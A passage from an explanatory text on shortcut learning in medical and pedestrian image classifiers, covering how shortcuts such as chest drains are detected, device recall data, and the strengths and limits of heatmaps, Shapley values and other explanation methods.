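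The chest drain is a more dangerous shortcut because it appears in hospitals everywhere. In a *pneumothorax*, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, and many of the NIH images labeled as pneumothorax show one. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to detect the easily visible drain instead of the pneumothorax itself, which can be subtle. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists the drain among the shortcuts that researchers have since documented.

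Suppose that 800 of 1,000 pneumothorax images show a drain. A classifier detects the pneumothorax in all 800 of these images, but in only 60 of the 200 without a drain. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it is only 30% for the patients without a drain, who have not been treated yet and need the diagnosis.

### Testing at outside hospitals

The most common check is to test the classifier on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. This showed that the pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers relied on the wrong cues, but it would not expose a classifier that relies on chest drains, because the new hospitals also use drains.

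DeGrave and colleagues found other clues that carry over between hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier could use sex as a clue and still pass a test at the new ones. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease. They may be right, but they didn't measure how much of the performance at new hospitals came from clues like sex and beam direction.

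A poor result at an outside hospital can also have several explanations. The patients there may have milder disease, or the radiologists may use a different standard for calling an image positive. A drop in performance is a good reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on one.

The choice of test patients can greatly affect a classifier's score, as the example of former gold miners in southern Africa shows. Many have *silicosis*, lung scarring caused by silica dust, and the dust also raises their risk of tuberculosis (TB). The two diseases can look alike on an X-ray, but they need different treatment, and the diagnosis affects a miner's claim for compensation. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Case for Local AI Development* that the best available software had an AUC above 0.98 for telling diseased lungs from normal ones, but the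 best AUC was only 0.81 for picking out TB among miners who might have TB, silicosis or both.

Software that recognises any damaged lung would do well on the easier task without being able to distinguish TB from silicosis. The cue is a real sign of disease, but it may be a sign of the wrong one. Testing the software at ten more hospitals would not reveal this if none of them treated silicosis patients.

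Terespolsky and colleagues also ran a publicly available TB classifier on about 2,000 miners' X-rays. They mapped these alongside international X-rays, placing images closer together the more similarly the classifier represented them. The international images separated clearly into those with and without TB. The miners' images formed a single cluster, and those without TB were closer to the international TB cases than to the international healthy ones. The researchers attribute this to the lack of African images in the training data. However, the miners' X-rays came from compensation claims, so some of the men without TB probably had silicosis, which should make their lungs look more like sick lungs than healthy ones. Maps of this type can also distort the distances between clusters.

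Low image resolution seems to contribute to the problem. Halving the resolution reduced accuracy for silicosis by up to 5% but did not reduce it for TB, perhaps because silicosis appears as fine spots. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks first trained on ordinary photographs, and warned that losing detail could make a classifier more likely to rely on shortcuts.

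### Splitting the results by patient group

In the marker example, the hospital could have found the fault using its own images, but only by recording which images had a marker and counting the two groups separately. The classifier detected none of the 100 pneumonia patients without a marker. Separating images with and without drains would expose a classifier that looks for drains. Zech and colleagues' result of 0.931 on images from two hospitals combined looked much less impressive once they separated the hospitals.

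Splitting the results can also reveal *under-diagnosis*, where a classifier labels sick people as healthy more often in one group than in others. Cajas and colleagues cite research in which networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, as well as reports of consistent gaps in error rates between groups, some of them in large pre-trained models. Terespolsky and colleagues describe an evaluation of 12 TB systems in the general South African population, in which several systems performed significantly worse in people over 55 and in people who had already had TB.

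A shortcut is only one possible cause of under-diagnosis. The training images may have included few people from the affected group, or the disease may look different in that group. Using the same threshold for every group can also cause it. If a classifier ranks patients correctly within each group but gives everyone in one group lower scores, the AUC will be the same for both groups, but the threshold will miss more of the sick patients in the lower-scoring group. Testers therefore need to compare the groups' miss rates at the threshold the hospital will use.

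Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. If a classifier finds 16 of 20 sick patients in a group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana were divided evenly by sex, there would be about 20 men and 20 women, and far fewer patients in most ethnic groups.

Labels can hide under-diagnosis altogether. Software extracted the labels for the NIH and Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had overlooked a disease more often in one group, the classifier would have learned to overlook it too, and the test would have counted its misses as correct. Detecting this error would require an independent diagnosis, such as a laboratory test or a later scan.

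### Removing or inserting the suspected cue

A more direct check is to change the suspected cue and leave the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues took X-rays of one patient with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the small markers that show left and right. After the swap, the classifier's COVID-19 score for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%.

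Any edit can disturb a classifier, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only 4 of them raised the score more than the marker did, so the marker clearly mattered. But it wasn't the only cue, because the score for the patient with COVID-19 fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% after the marker swap, which would not have changed the diagnosis.

This method works only if someone already suspects the right cue. Heatmaps can suggest candidates, although researchers disagree about how reliable they are. Terespolsky and colleagues compared three networks on an international set of X-rays. Two were about 80% accurate. The third was 95% accurate, but in its heatmap it appeared to be responding to a letter "J" in the corner of the image. They show only one example for each network, so this is only a suspicion. Erasing the letter from many images and running the network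 on them again would test it.

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for cues with a *generative adversarial network*. One part redraws healthy X-rays to resemble COVID-19 images, while another is trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones. Anything the first part changes is a possible cue. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images.

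Some cues are too spread out to cut from an image, like the differences between hospitals that Zech and colleagues found in most regions of an X-ray. Researchers can instead weaken one type of information at a time. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues blurred the lungs to weaken texture, shuffled 16 tiles of the image to disrupt shape, and halved the brightness. If one change reduced the score for the correct answer much more than the others, they treated the classifier as too dependent on that type of information. They also penalised this dependence during training, along with attention outside the lungs, and a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

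But the training and test images came from the same collection, gathered from many sources, so the improved classifier might still recognise the source. The researchers also seem to have added altered copies of images from the rarer classes before dividing the collection. If so, versions of one patient's X-ray could have ended up in both training and testing. Only a test at outside hospitals could show whether the method removes shortcuts.

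### Probing what the network represents

The last check examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before it gives a diagnosis. A tester collects the embeddings of many images and trains a simple program to predict from them something that shouldn't matter, such as the hospital or the patient's race. If the program succeeds, a classifier could use that information too. This check is especially relevant for large pre-trained models, because many hospitals and companies can build classifiers on the same embeddings and inherit the same shortcut.

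Cajas and colleagues write the condition they look for as

*I*(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

where *E* is the embedding, *A* is an attribute such as sex, and *Y* is the diagnosis. It means that among patients with the same diagnosis, the embedding still carries information about the attribute. They applied 13 detection methods to X-rays from two American collections. The networks included RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, two large models pre-trained on medical images, and DINOv2, a general image model.

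The methods often disagreed. In the larger set of tests, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected sex, depending on the network, and 6 or 7 detected age and race. But three of the methods also reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10, 3 to 5 detected sex in one collection and 2 or 3 did in the other. Within each network, every method gave the same result for age as for race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to their yes-or-no thresholds hiding real differences.

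They conclude that demographic information is detectable in all the networks. This is plausible, because other researchers have predicted race directly from X-rays, but the study's adjusted counts support it only weakly. Disagreement between methods also doesn't rule out a shortcut. Even when the study's researchers planted a very strong one in artificial data, 4 of the 12 methods they tried never detected it.

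Finding information in an embedding also doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. A chest X-ray shows the shape of the body, so a good description of the image will often reveal the patient's sex. Similarly, Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital, but they needed the five training sets to show that a pneumonia classifier used that information. Probing is most useful for finding cues to test in such experiments.

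### From errors in studies to harm in patients

All these experiments used stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the results. Most of the classifiers were research models that no hospital had bought. The experiments show that shortcuts are common and can cause large errors, but not how many patients a shortcut has harmed. Researchers have to use the records of devices on the market to find that out.

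Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Counting each device in each recall separately, there were 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 to diagnostic or measurement errors.

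These 109 recalls belong to a category that covers errors in any kind of AI-enabled device, including devices that take measurements, so they are not a count of classifiers that misread scans. A company can also recall a device before anyone is hurt. None of the published categories separates shortcuts from other causes.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation in an earlier study, but Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7%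 with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

Recall rates differed more clearly by type of product. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products, which include many image classifiers. Software-only products may have fewer faults, but companies can also fix them through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues counted only if the company had labelled them as recalls.

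Ren, Zheng and colleagues also searched for reports of problems in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 826 of the 903 devices. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 had no matching report in either source, so an absence of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

These databases are especially likely to miss harm from classifiers. Manufacturers must report problems to the FDA, but doctors report voluntarily and can only report errors they notice. When a classifier misses a tumour, another hospital may find the cancer a year later without knowing that software read the first scan. If a radiologist signed the report on that scan, the missed tumour looks like the radiologist's mistake.

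A shortcut is harder still to notice, because each error looks like an ordinary miss. Someone has to compare many patients to find that, for example, nearly all the missed cases lacked a chest drain. Few companies have done the studies that would reveal such a pattern. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the overwhelming majority had no linked study that tracked patients' outcomes. A hospital can do part of this work itself if it saves the classifier's score for every scan and compares the scores with the patients' eventual diagnoses, separately for groups such as patients with and without a drain.

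## Asking a classifier why it decided as it did

To find a cue worth testing, engineers often start by using a separate method to explain one of the classifier's decisions after it has been made. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Several methods can produce one, and they explain different things about the decision.

Take again the man with the surfboard, who scored 0.41 for "pedestrian" against a threshold of 0.5. Why was the score so low? (All the numbers about him are invented.)

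### Heatmaps from slopes

A gradient heatmap, the simplest kind, uses the same calculus as training but keeps the weights fixed. It computes how the pedestrian score *y* changes with each pixel *x*, which is the slope ∂*y*/∂*x*. Bright areas mark the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most.

Raw slopes tend to make a speckled picture, so many engineers prefer Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the idea to a network's last convolutional layer, whose features are closer to object parts than to edges. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature *k* in one cell of that layer's coarse grid. The method averages the slope of the score over all *Z* cells, which gives each feature a single weight:

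*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

It then adds up the weighted features in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose one feature responds to legs and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to large flat surfaces and has a weight of −0.4. In a cell over the man's legs, the features are 1.0 and 0.1, so the total is 0.56 and the cell is bright. In a cell over the surfboard, they are 0.1 and 1.2, so the total is −0.42. Negative totals are set to zero, which makes the surfboard look as blank as empty road.

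Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative totals to show where the evidence for a category was. When a pedestrian scores too low, the evidence against that category may matter more, but a standard Grad-CAM map leaves it out.

### Covering parts of the image

A tester can also cover parts of the image and see what happens to the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did this for classifiers with thousands of random masks. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method to detectors and called it D-RISE. It works as follows:

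1. The tester chooses a target, meaning a box and a category.
2. The software makes about 5,000 masks, each of which hides a random half or so of the image in blurry-edged blocks.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image and picks the candidate box most similar to the target. The similarity is the overlap of the two boxes multiplied by the agreement of their category scores, and by the detector's score for containing any object if it has one.
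4. Each pixel's brightness is the sum of the similarities for all the masks that left it visible.

If the detector finds the man mainly when his legs are visible, his legs will be bright in the resulting heat map. The method needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an outside tester can use it without seeing the weights. It took 70 to 170 seconds per image on Petsiuk and colleagues' hardware, which is fast enough for a laboratory but too slow for a moving car.

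Covering part of a street scene with a grey block produces an image unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because the image is unusual, rather than because the block hides an important part.

### Sharing out the score

Parts of an image can also affect the score in combination, so covering each one separately gives misleading results. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for this by dividing the score among the parts. Suppose the tester splits the image of the man into his legs, upper body and surfboard, and measures the score with every combination of these parts visible.

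| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Legs | 0.35 |
| Upper body | 0.25 |
| Surfboard | 0.05 |
| Legs and upper body | 0.73 |
| Legs and surfboard | 0.25 |
| Upper body and surfboard | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.41 |

The three parts can be uncovered in six orders. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is uncovered, taken over all six orders. Uncovering the surfboard doesn't change the score if it comes first, lowers it by 0.10 if it comes second and lowers it by 0.32 if it comes last. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the surfboard's Shapley value is −0.14. The values for the legs and upper body are +0.30 and +0.20. The three values add up to 0.36, which is the difference between the score with all three parts visible and the score with nothing visible.

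Unlike Grad-CAM, this method reports evidence against a detection. *BSED* (2023) applied it to a detector that had misclassified a person. The background lowered the "person" score, and masking the background pixels that lowered it most brought the output closer to the correct detection. But the method needs 8 images for three parts and more than a million for 20, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample.

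### The smallest change that flips the decision

An investigator may care less about how the score of 0.41 arose than about what would have raised it to 0.5. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. For an image *x*, the software searches for the image *x*′ that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) while *f*(*x*′) ≥ 0.5

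where *f* is the pedestrian score and *d* measures how far apart the two images are.

With a loan application, the change that would reverse the decision might be "an income £2,000 higher". With images, it is often a faint pattern of noise that no person can see. That answer is correct, because the noise would have made the car detect the man, but it doesn't help anyone understand the miss. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they redrew healthy X-rays to resemble COVID-19 images. The search has become quick. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) estimates that about 3,000 such optimisations on three driving models take 50 minutes, or a second each.

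### Concepts inside the network

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered to the classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the surfboard, the network might be reacting to the board's colour, its straight edge or the fact that it hides an arm.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to test whether a named concept raises or lowers a classifier's score. To test how "carrying a large object" affects a pedestrian detector, an engineer runs two sets of photographs through the network, one of people carrying large objects and one chosen at random. A simple program finds the direction *v*, in the space of the network's internal values, that best separates the two sets. The engineer computes the slope of the pedestrian score along *v* for many pedestrians and counts how often it is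 positive. If it is positive for only 10% of them, the concept usually lowers the score. The engineer also repeats the test with random photographs in place of the concept photographs, to see how extreme a result chance alone produces.

Somebody still has to think of the concept. *Sparse autoencoders* try to remove that requirement by producing a list of candidates. They are needed because single neurons are hard to interpret: one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula. If *a* is the list of a network's internal values at one layer, a small second network computes a much longer list

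*E*(*a*) = max(0, *W*(*a* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

and tries to rebuild *a* from it. Engineers train the second network to rebuild *a* accurately with as few non-zero entries as possible. Each entry then tends to stand for one pattern, and a person names it by looking at the images that activate it most.

Most of this work began with language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended it to several kinds of image model and found that the entries could steer what an image generator drew. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the entries as hypotheses, which seems right. An entry named "vertical board" might be active for the man with the surfboard, but the name is a person's guess. To check whether the entry matters, an engineer has to set it to zero and see if the score rises.

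### When there is no box to explain

The man with the surfboard is an easy case because the detector produced a box and a score for him. For many missed pedestrians, the final output contains neither, so a gradient method has no score to start from.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked inside two object detectors to find where the missed objects were lost. On a standard collection of photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of objects and RetinaNet missed 33%. The table shows how the misses divided among five points of failure.

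| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered it well enough | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| A good candidate existed, but the network moved it off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The network scored every well-placed box as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The network gave a well-placed box another category | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box with a higher score displaced the correct one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

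A person can be missing from the output because no candidate box covered them or because the network scored them as background, and the output doesn't show which. A visible error can also suggest the wrong cause. Most badly placed boxes came from faults in the classification stage, not in the part that positions boxes.

The pattern also changed with the setting. When a person rotated objects in front of a robot, so that the camera saw them from odd angles, confusion between categories became the main cause of misses. An engineer who had studied only the standard photographs would have expected a different cause. On images from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of misses were objects scored as background.

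Faster R-CNN produces a well-placed candidate box at some stage for about 80% of the objects it misses. An engineer with full access can recover that box and compute a heatmap from its score if the exact image and software version still exist. This method doesn't work for the other 20%, because they never had a well-placed box.

D-RISE avoids this difficulty because the tester can set the target to a box that the detector never produced. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the resulting map highlighted its straps. They suggest that such a map means the network found useful features but lost the object later, for instance when it pruned overlapping boxes, and that a blank map means it never learned the features. Pruning is an unlikely cause, since Miller and colleagues found that low classification scores caused far more misses. *Interpreting Object-level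 Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) gives another kind of explanation, that similar objects or the surroundings interfered with a detection, as a corkboard seemed to do in one image.

Readers should interpret maps of complete misses with extra caution. If the detector reports nothing like the target under nearly every mask, the map depends on a few low similarity scores, so random variation can shape it.

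### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

A heatmap that highlights a pedestrian may reveal little about what the classifier has learned, however convincing it looks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until it could no longer recognise anything, and then recomputed the heatmaps. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change drastically.

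Randomising the classifier's layers hardly changed the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, but it did change those from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM. The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values were scrambled.

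They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape. The researchers found that such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

Researchers still run this check on newer systems, with mixed results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that a more modern detector passed more of the tests than Faster R-CNN and an older detector called SSD, whose heatmaps did not respond to random weights. *FedXCrop* (2026) measured how well the maps for a leaf-disease classifier agreed before and after randomisation, where 1 means the same ranking of pixels and 0 means no relation. After the last layer was randomised, the agreement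 was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's maps had pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but diseased spots have edges, so a map that mostly follows edges will find them whatever the classifier relies on.

In *Mechanism Parity*, heatmaps for a steering network still had an agreement score of 0.56 with the originals when every weight was random. Loosely speaking, more than half of the ranking came from the image and the network's layout. Using a bigger network may not fix this, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations did not consistently improve with size.

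Passing the check is only a minimum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges known shortcomings in randomising from the output backwards. A stronger test is to plant a cue and see whether the method finds it. Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant in a detector's training images. When they later moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a small, strong cue, but it doesn't show that it would find one spread over the whole image, like the differences between hospitals in chest X-rays.

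### What an attribution cannot tell you

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that better software cannot remove. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the values it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Shapley-based methods and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their developers present as advantages.

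Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The theorem concerns any rule that answers this from the attribution alone. For any model class about as flexible as an ordinary neural network,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates are for the worst case among the models the user might be facing. A coin toss achieves specificity = 1 − sensitivity, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

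The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the image but receive the same attribution because of how they differ far from it. A model with one input shows how an attribution can fail to reflect behaviour near the input. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*, with an input of 1 and a baseline of two examples, 0.8 and −0.8. The output is 0 at the input, and −0.16 and 1.44 at the baseline examples, which average 0.64. Since there is only one feature, a complete method must give it the whole difference, 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. A user would conclude that the feature lowers the output. But at 1.1 the output is 0.11, so raising the feature raises it. The attribution correctly compares the output at 1 with the baseline average, but the user needed to know how the output changes near 1.

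The surfboard has a milder version of this problem. Its Shapley value is −0.14, yet covering it would raise the score by 0.32, from 0.41 to 0.73. Someone who subtracted the Shapley value would expect a score of 0.55.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on real networks, since a worst-case proof doesn't show how well they work in practice. On image classifiers, Shapley-based values, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other local methods were all close to random guessing at identifying which features mattered. But the experiment treated single pixels as features, and someone investigating a missed pedestrian needs to know about larger regions. It provides weaker evidence about those, although the theorem extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution problems arise even with very simple functions if features are correlated, and that scoring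 groups of features can help avoid them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To learn whether the surfboard lowers the score, the tester should change the surfboard and run the detector again.

### An audit of pedestrian heatmaps

Researchers often grade heatmaps by *deletion*. They remove pixels one after another, starting with the brightest on the map, and record how fast the detector's score falls. If the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the detector relies on, the score should fall quickly. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined whether this grade is reliable for pedestrian detection.

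The audit used one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, and two collections of video from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 pedestrians from each and kept those the detector found, 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. He set the confidence threshold at 0.001 so very weak detections would count. Before computing any explanation, he divided the detected pedestrians in each collection into thirds by confidence. He then drew 100 from each third, 600 in all.

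For each pedestrian he cropped the image to about three times the width and height of the box and made a D-RISE heatmap with 2,000 masks, repeated five times with different random masks. For comparison he used EigenCAM, which summarises the main pattern in one layer of the network without reference to any category. He then blacked out pixels in 25 steps and recorded the *response* at each step, which is the score of the best remaining pedestrian box multiplied by its overlap with the original box. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these responses, and a heatmap with a lower score counts as more faithful.

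| Confidence | PIE: response before deletion | PIE: deletion score | JAAD: response before deletion | JAAD: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.434 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.161 |

The weakest detections have the lowest deletion scores in the table, probably largely because their curves start lower. A curve that starts at 0.229 has much less room for area beneath it than one that starts at 0.742. The low scores therefore don't show on their own that explanations are more faithful for doubtful pedestrians, the ones an engineer most wants explained. The correlation between the starting response and the deletion score was 0.76 overall, 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Dividing each deletion score by its starting response gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for PIE and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for JAAD, which removes most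 of the trend. This division is only a rough check, since Florez-Zela found that a normalised score became unstable for weak detections.

He instead compared PIE and JAAD only among pedestrians with similar starting responses.

| Response before deletion | PIE score minus JAAD score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
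| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 |

The three middle differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Controlling for confidence therefore removed any basis for ranking strong detections against weak ones, but the same method on the same detector still gave less faithful maps for PIE than for the other collection. The audit does not establish why, though the size of the pedestrians, the lighting and partial occlusion could all contribute. A company that checked its heatmaps on footage from one city should not assume that they are equally faithful in another.

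D-RISE did far better than EigenCAM, with an average deletion score of 0.112 against 0.350. The comparison somewhat favours D-RISE, which builds its map by hiding pixels, as the test does. EigenCAM's scores also rose with the starting response (a correlation of 0.74), so the fault probably lies in the deletion test and not in one type of heatmap.

The audit could include only pedestrians the detector had found. About 27% of the sampled pedestrians in PIE and 21% in JAAD had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. It therefore has no graded explanations for these pedestrians, the people a car would be most likely to hit.

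### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiments. A heatmap might help if it showed that the software had relied on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case descriptions, or *vignettes*, of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, including one that tended to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

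On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost with the biased AI (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

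The type of explanation can also matter. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice, along with either the important area marked or similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Compared with similar images, marking the area made physicians more likely to accept correct advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice. The earlier experiment with right and wrong feedback on X-rays can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the decision, because participants saw both together.

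People in other studies had an easier task. Petsiuk and colleagues showed 32 people pairs of D-RISE maps from a strong and a weak detector, both of which had found the object correctly. Of the responses, 50.2% favoured the stronger detector's map and 27.4% the weaker one's. This suggests people can sometimes recognise a better model from its heatmaps, but nobody had to notice a mistake. In their review of medical studies, Aravindkumar and colleagues found that many imaging papers judged explanations only by how plausible they looked, and that very few measured any effect on clinicians' performance.

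The results may be weak because a heatmap seldom obviously contradicts the software's advice. When software reports pneumonia, it will often highlight part of a lung whether it is right or wrong. An engineer who compares hundreds of maps may notice a pattern that a doctor looking at one patient cannot.

### Models built to be understood

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should build models whose reasoning they can follow from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also notes that a heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image but not how the network used it. For a photograph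 of a husky, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" can look almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". In her view, the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate is often a myth.

Rudin's best evidence concerns tables of meaningful data, such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, where simple rules often match complex models. A pixel has no such meaning by itself. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, state the usual objection that transparent models such as decision trees often lack the capacity for detailed images. Rudin answers this objection by keeping a neural network but constraining its last steps, for instance by making it compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples. A person can then read the decision as "this edge of the lump resembles that one".

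In comparisons on images, interpretable models range from performing as well as opaque ones to performing a few points worse. Selvaraju and colleagues report figures for an older design called CAM, whose final step is so simple that its heatmap adds up exactly to the score. It misclassified 33.4% of everyday photographs, against 30.4% for a similar network without that constraint. In mammography, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a network that compares the edges of breast lumps with earlier cases. It classified those edges no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same data. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) predicts the risk of breast cancer from differences between the left and right breast. Its AUC for cancer within five years was 0.66, against 0.71 for the opaque model it simplifies. Rudin co-authored both mammography papers, so one of her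 group's comparisons shows a loss.

For driving, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from camera images while weighting some regions more than others, and found that this did not reduce its accuracy. The region weights were not a reliable explanation by themselves, so Kim and Canny masked each highlighted region to see whether it affected the steering, and filtered out those that did not. Newer designs make it easier to see how much each part of an image contributes. One example is the network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose heatmaps do change when its parameters are randomised.

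Rudin is right that a readable model sometimes loses no accuracy, and that people should measure the loss before assuming there is one. But these image models are only partly readable. AsymMirai shows where the left and right breasts differ, but an ordinary deep network still computes what counts as a difference. A detector built from stored examples could likewise show that it matched the surfboard to part of a van, but not why. That would still be more useful than a heatmap, because the engineer would know which match to correct. Whether a regulator should insist on such designs also depends on how many people any lost accuracy would harm.

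### From an explanation to a cause

Suppose the Shapley values, a concept test and a sparse autoencoder all suggest that the surfboard lowered the man's score. The engineer still has only a good hypothesis, because all three methods draw on the same network and the same frame, and each can mislead in the ways described above.

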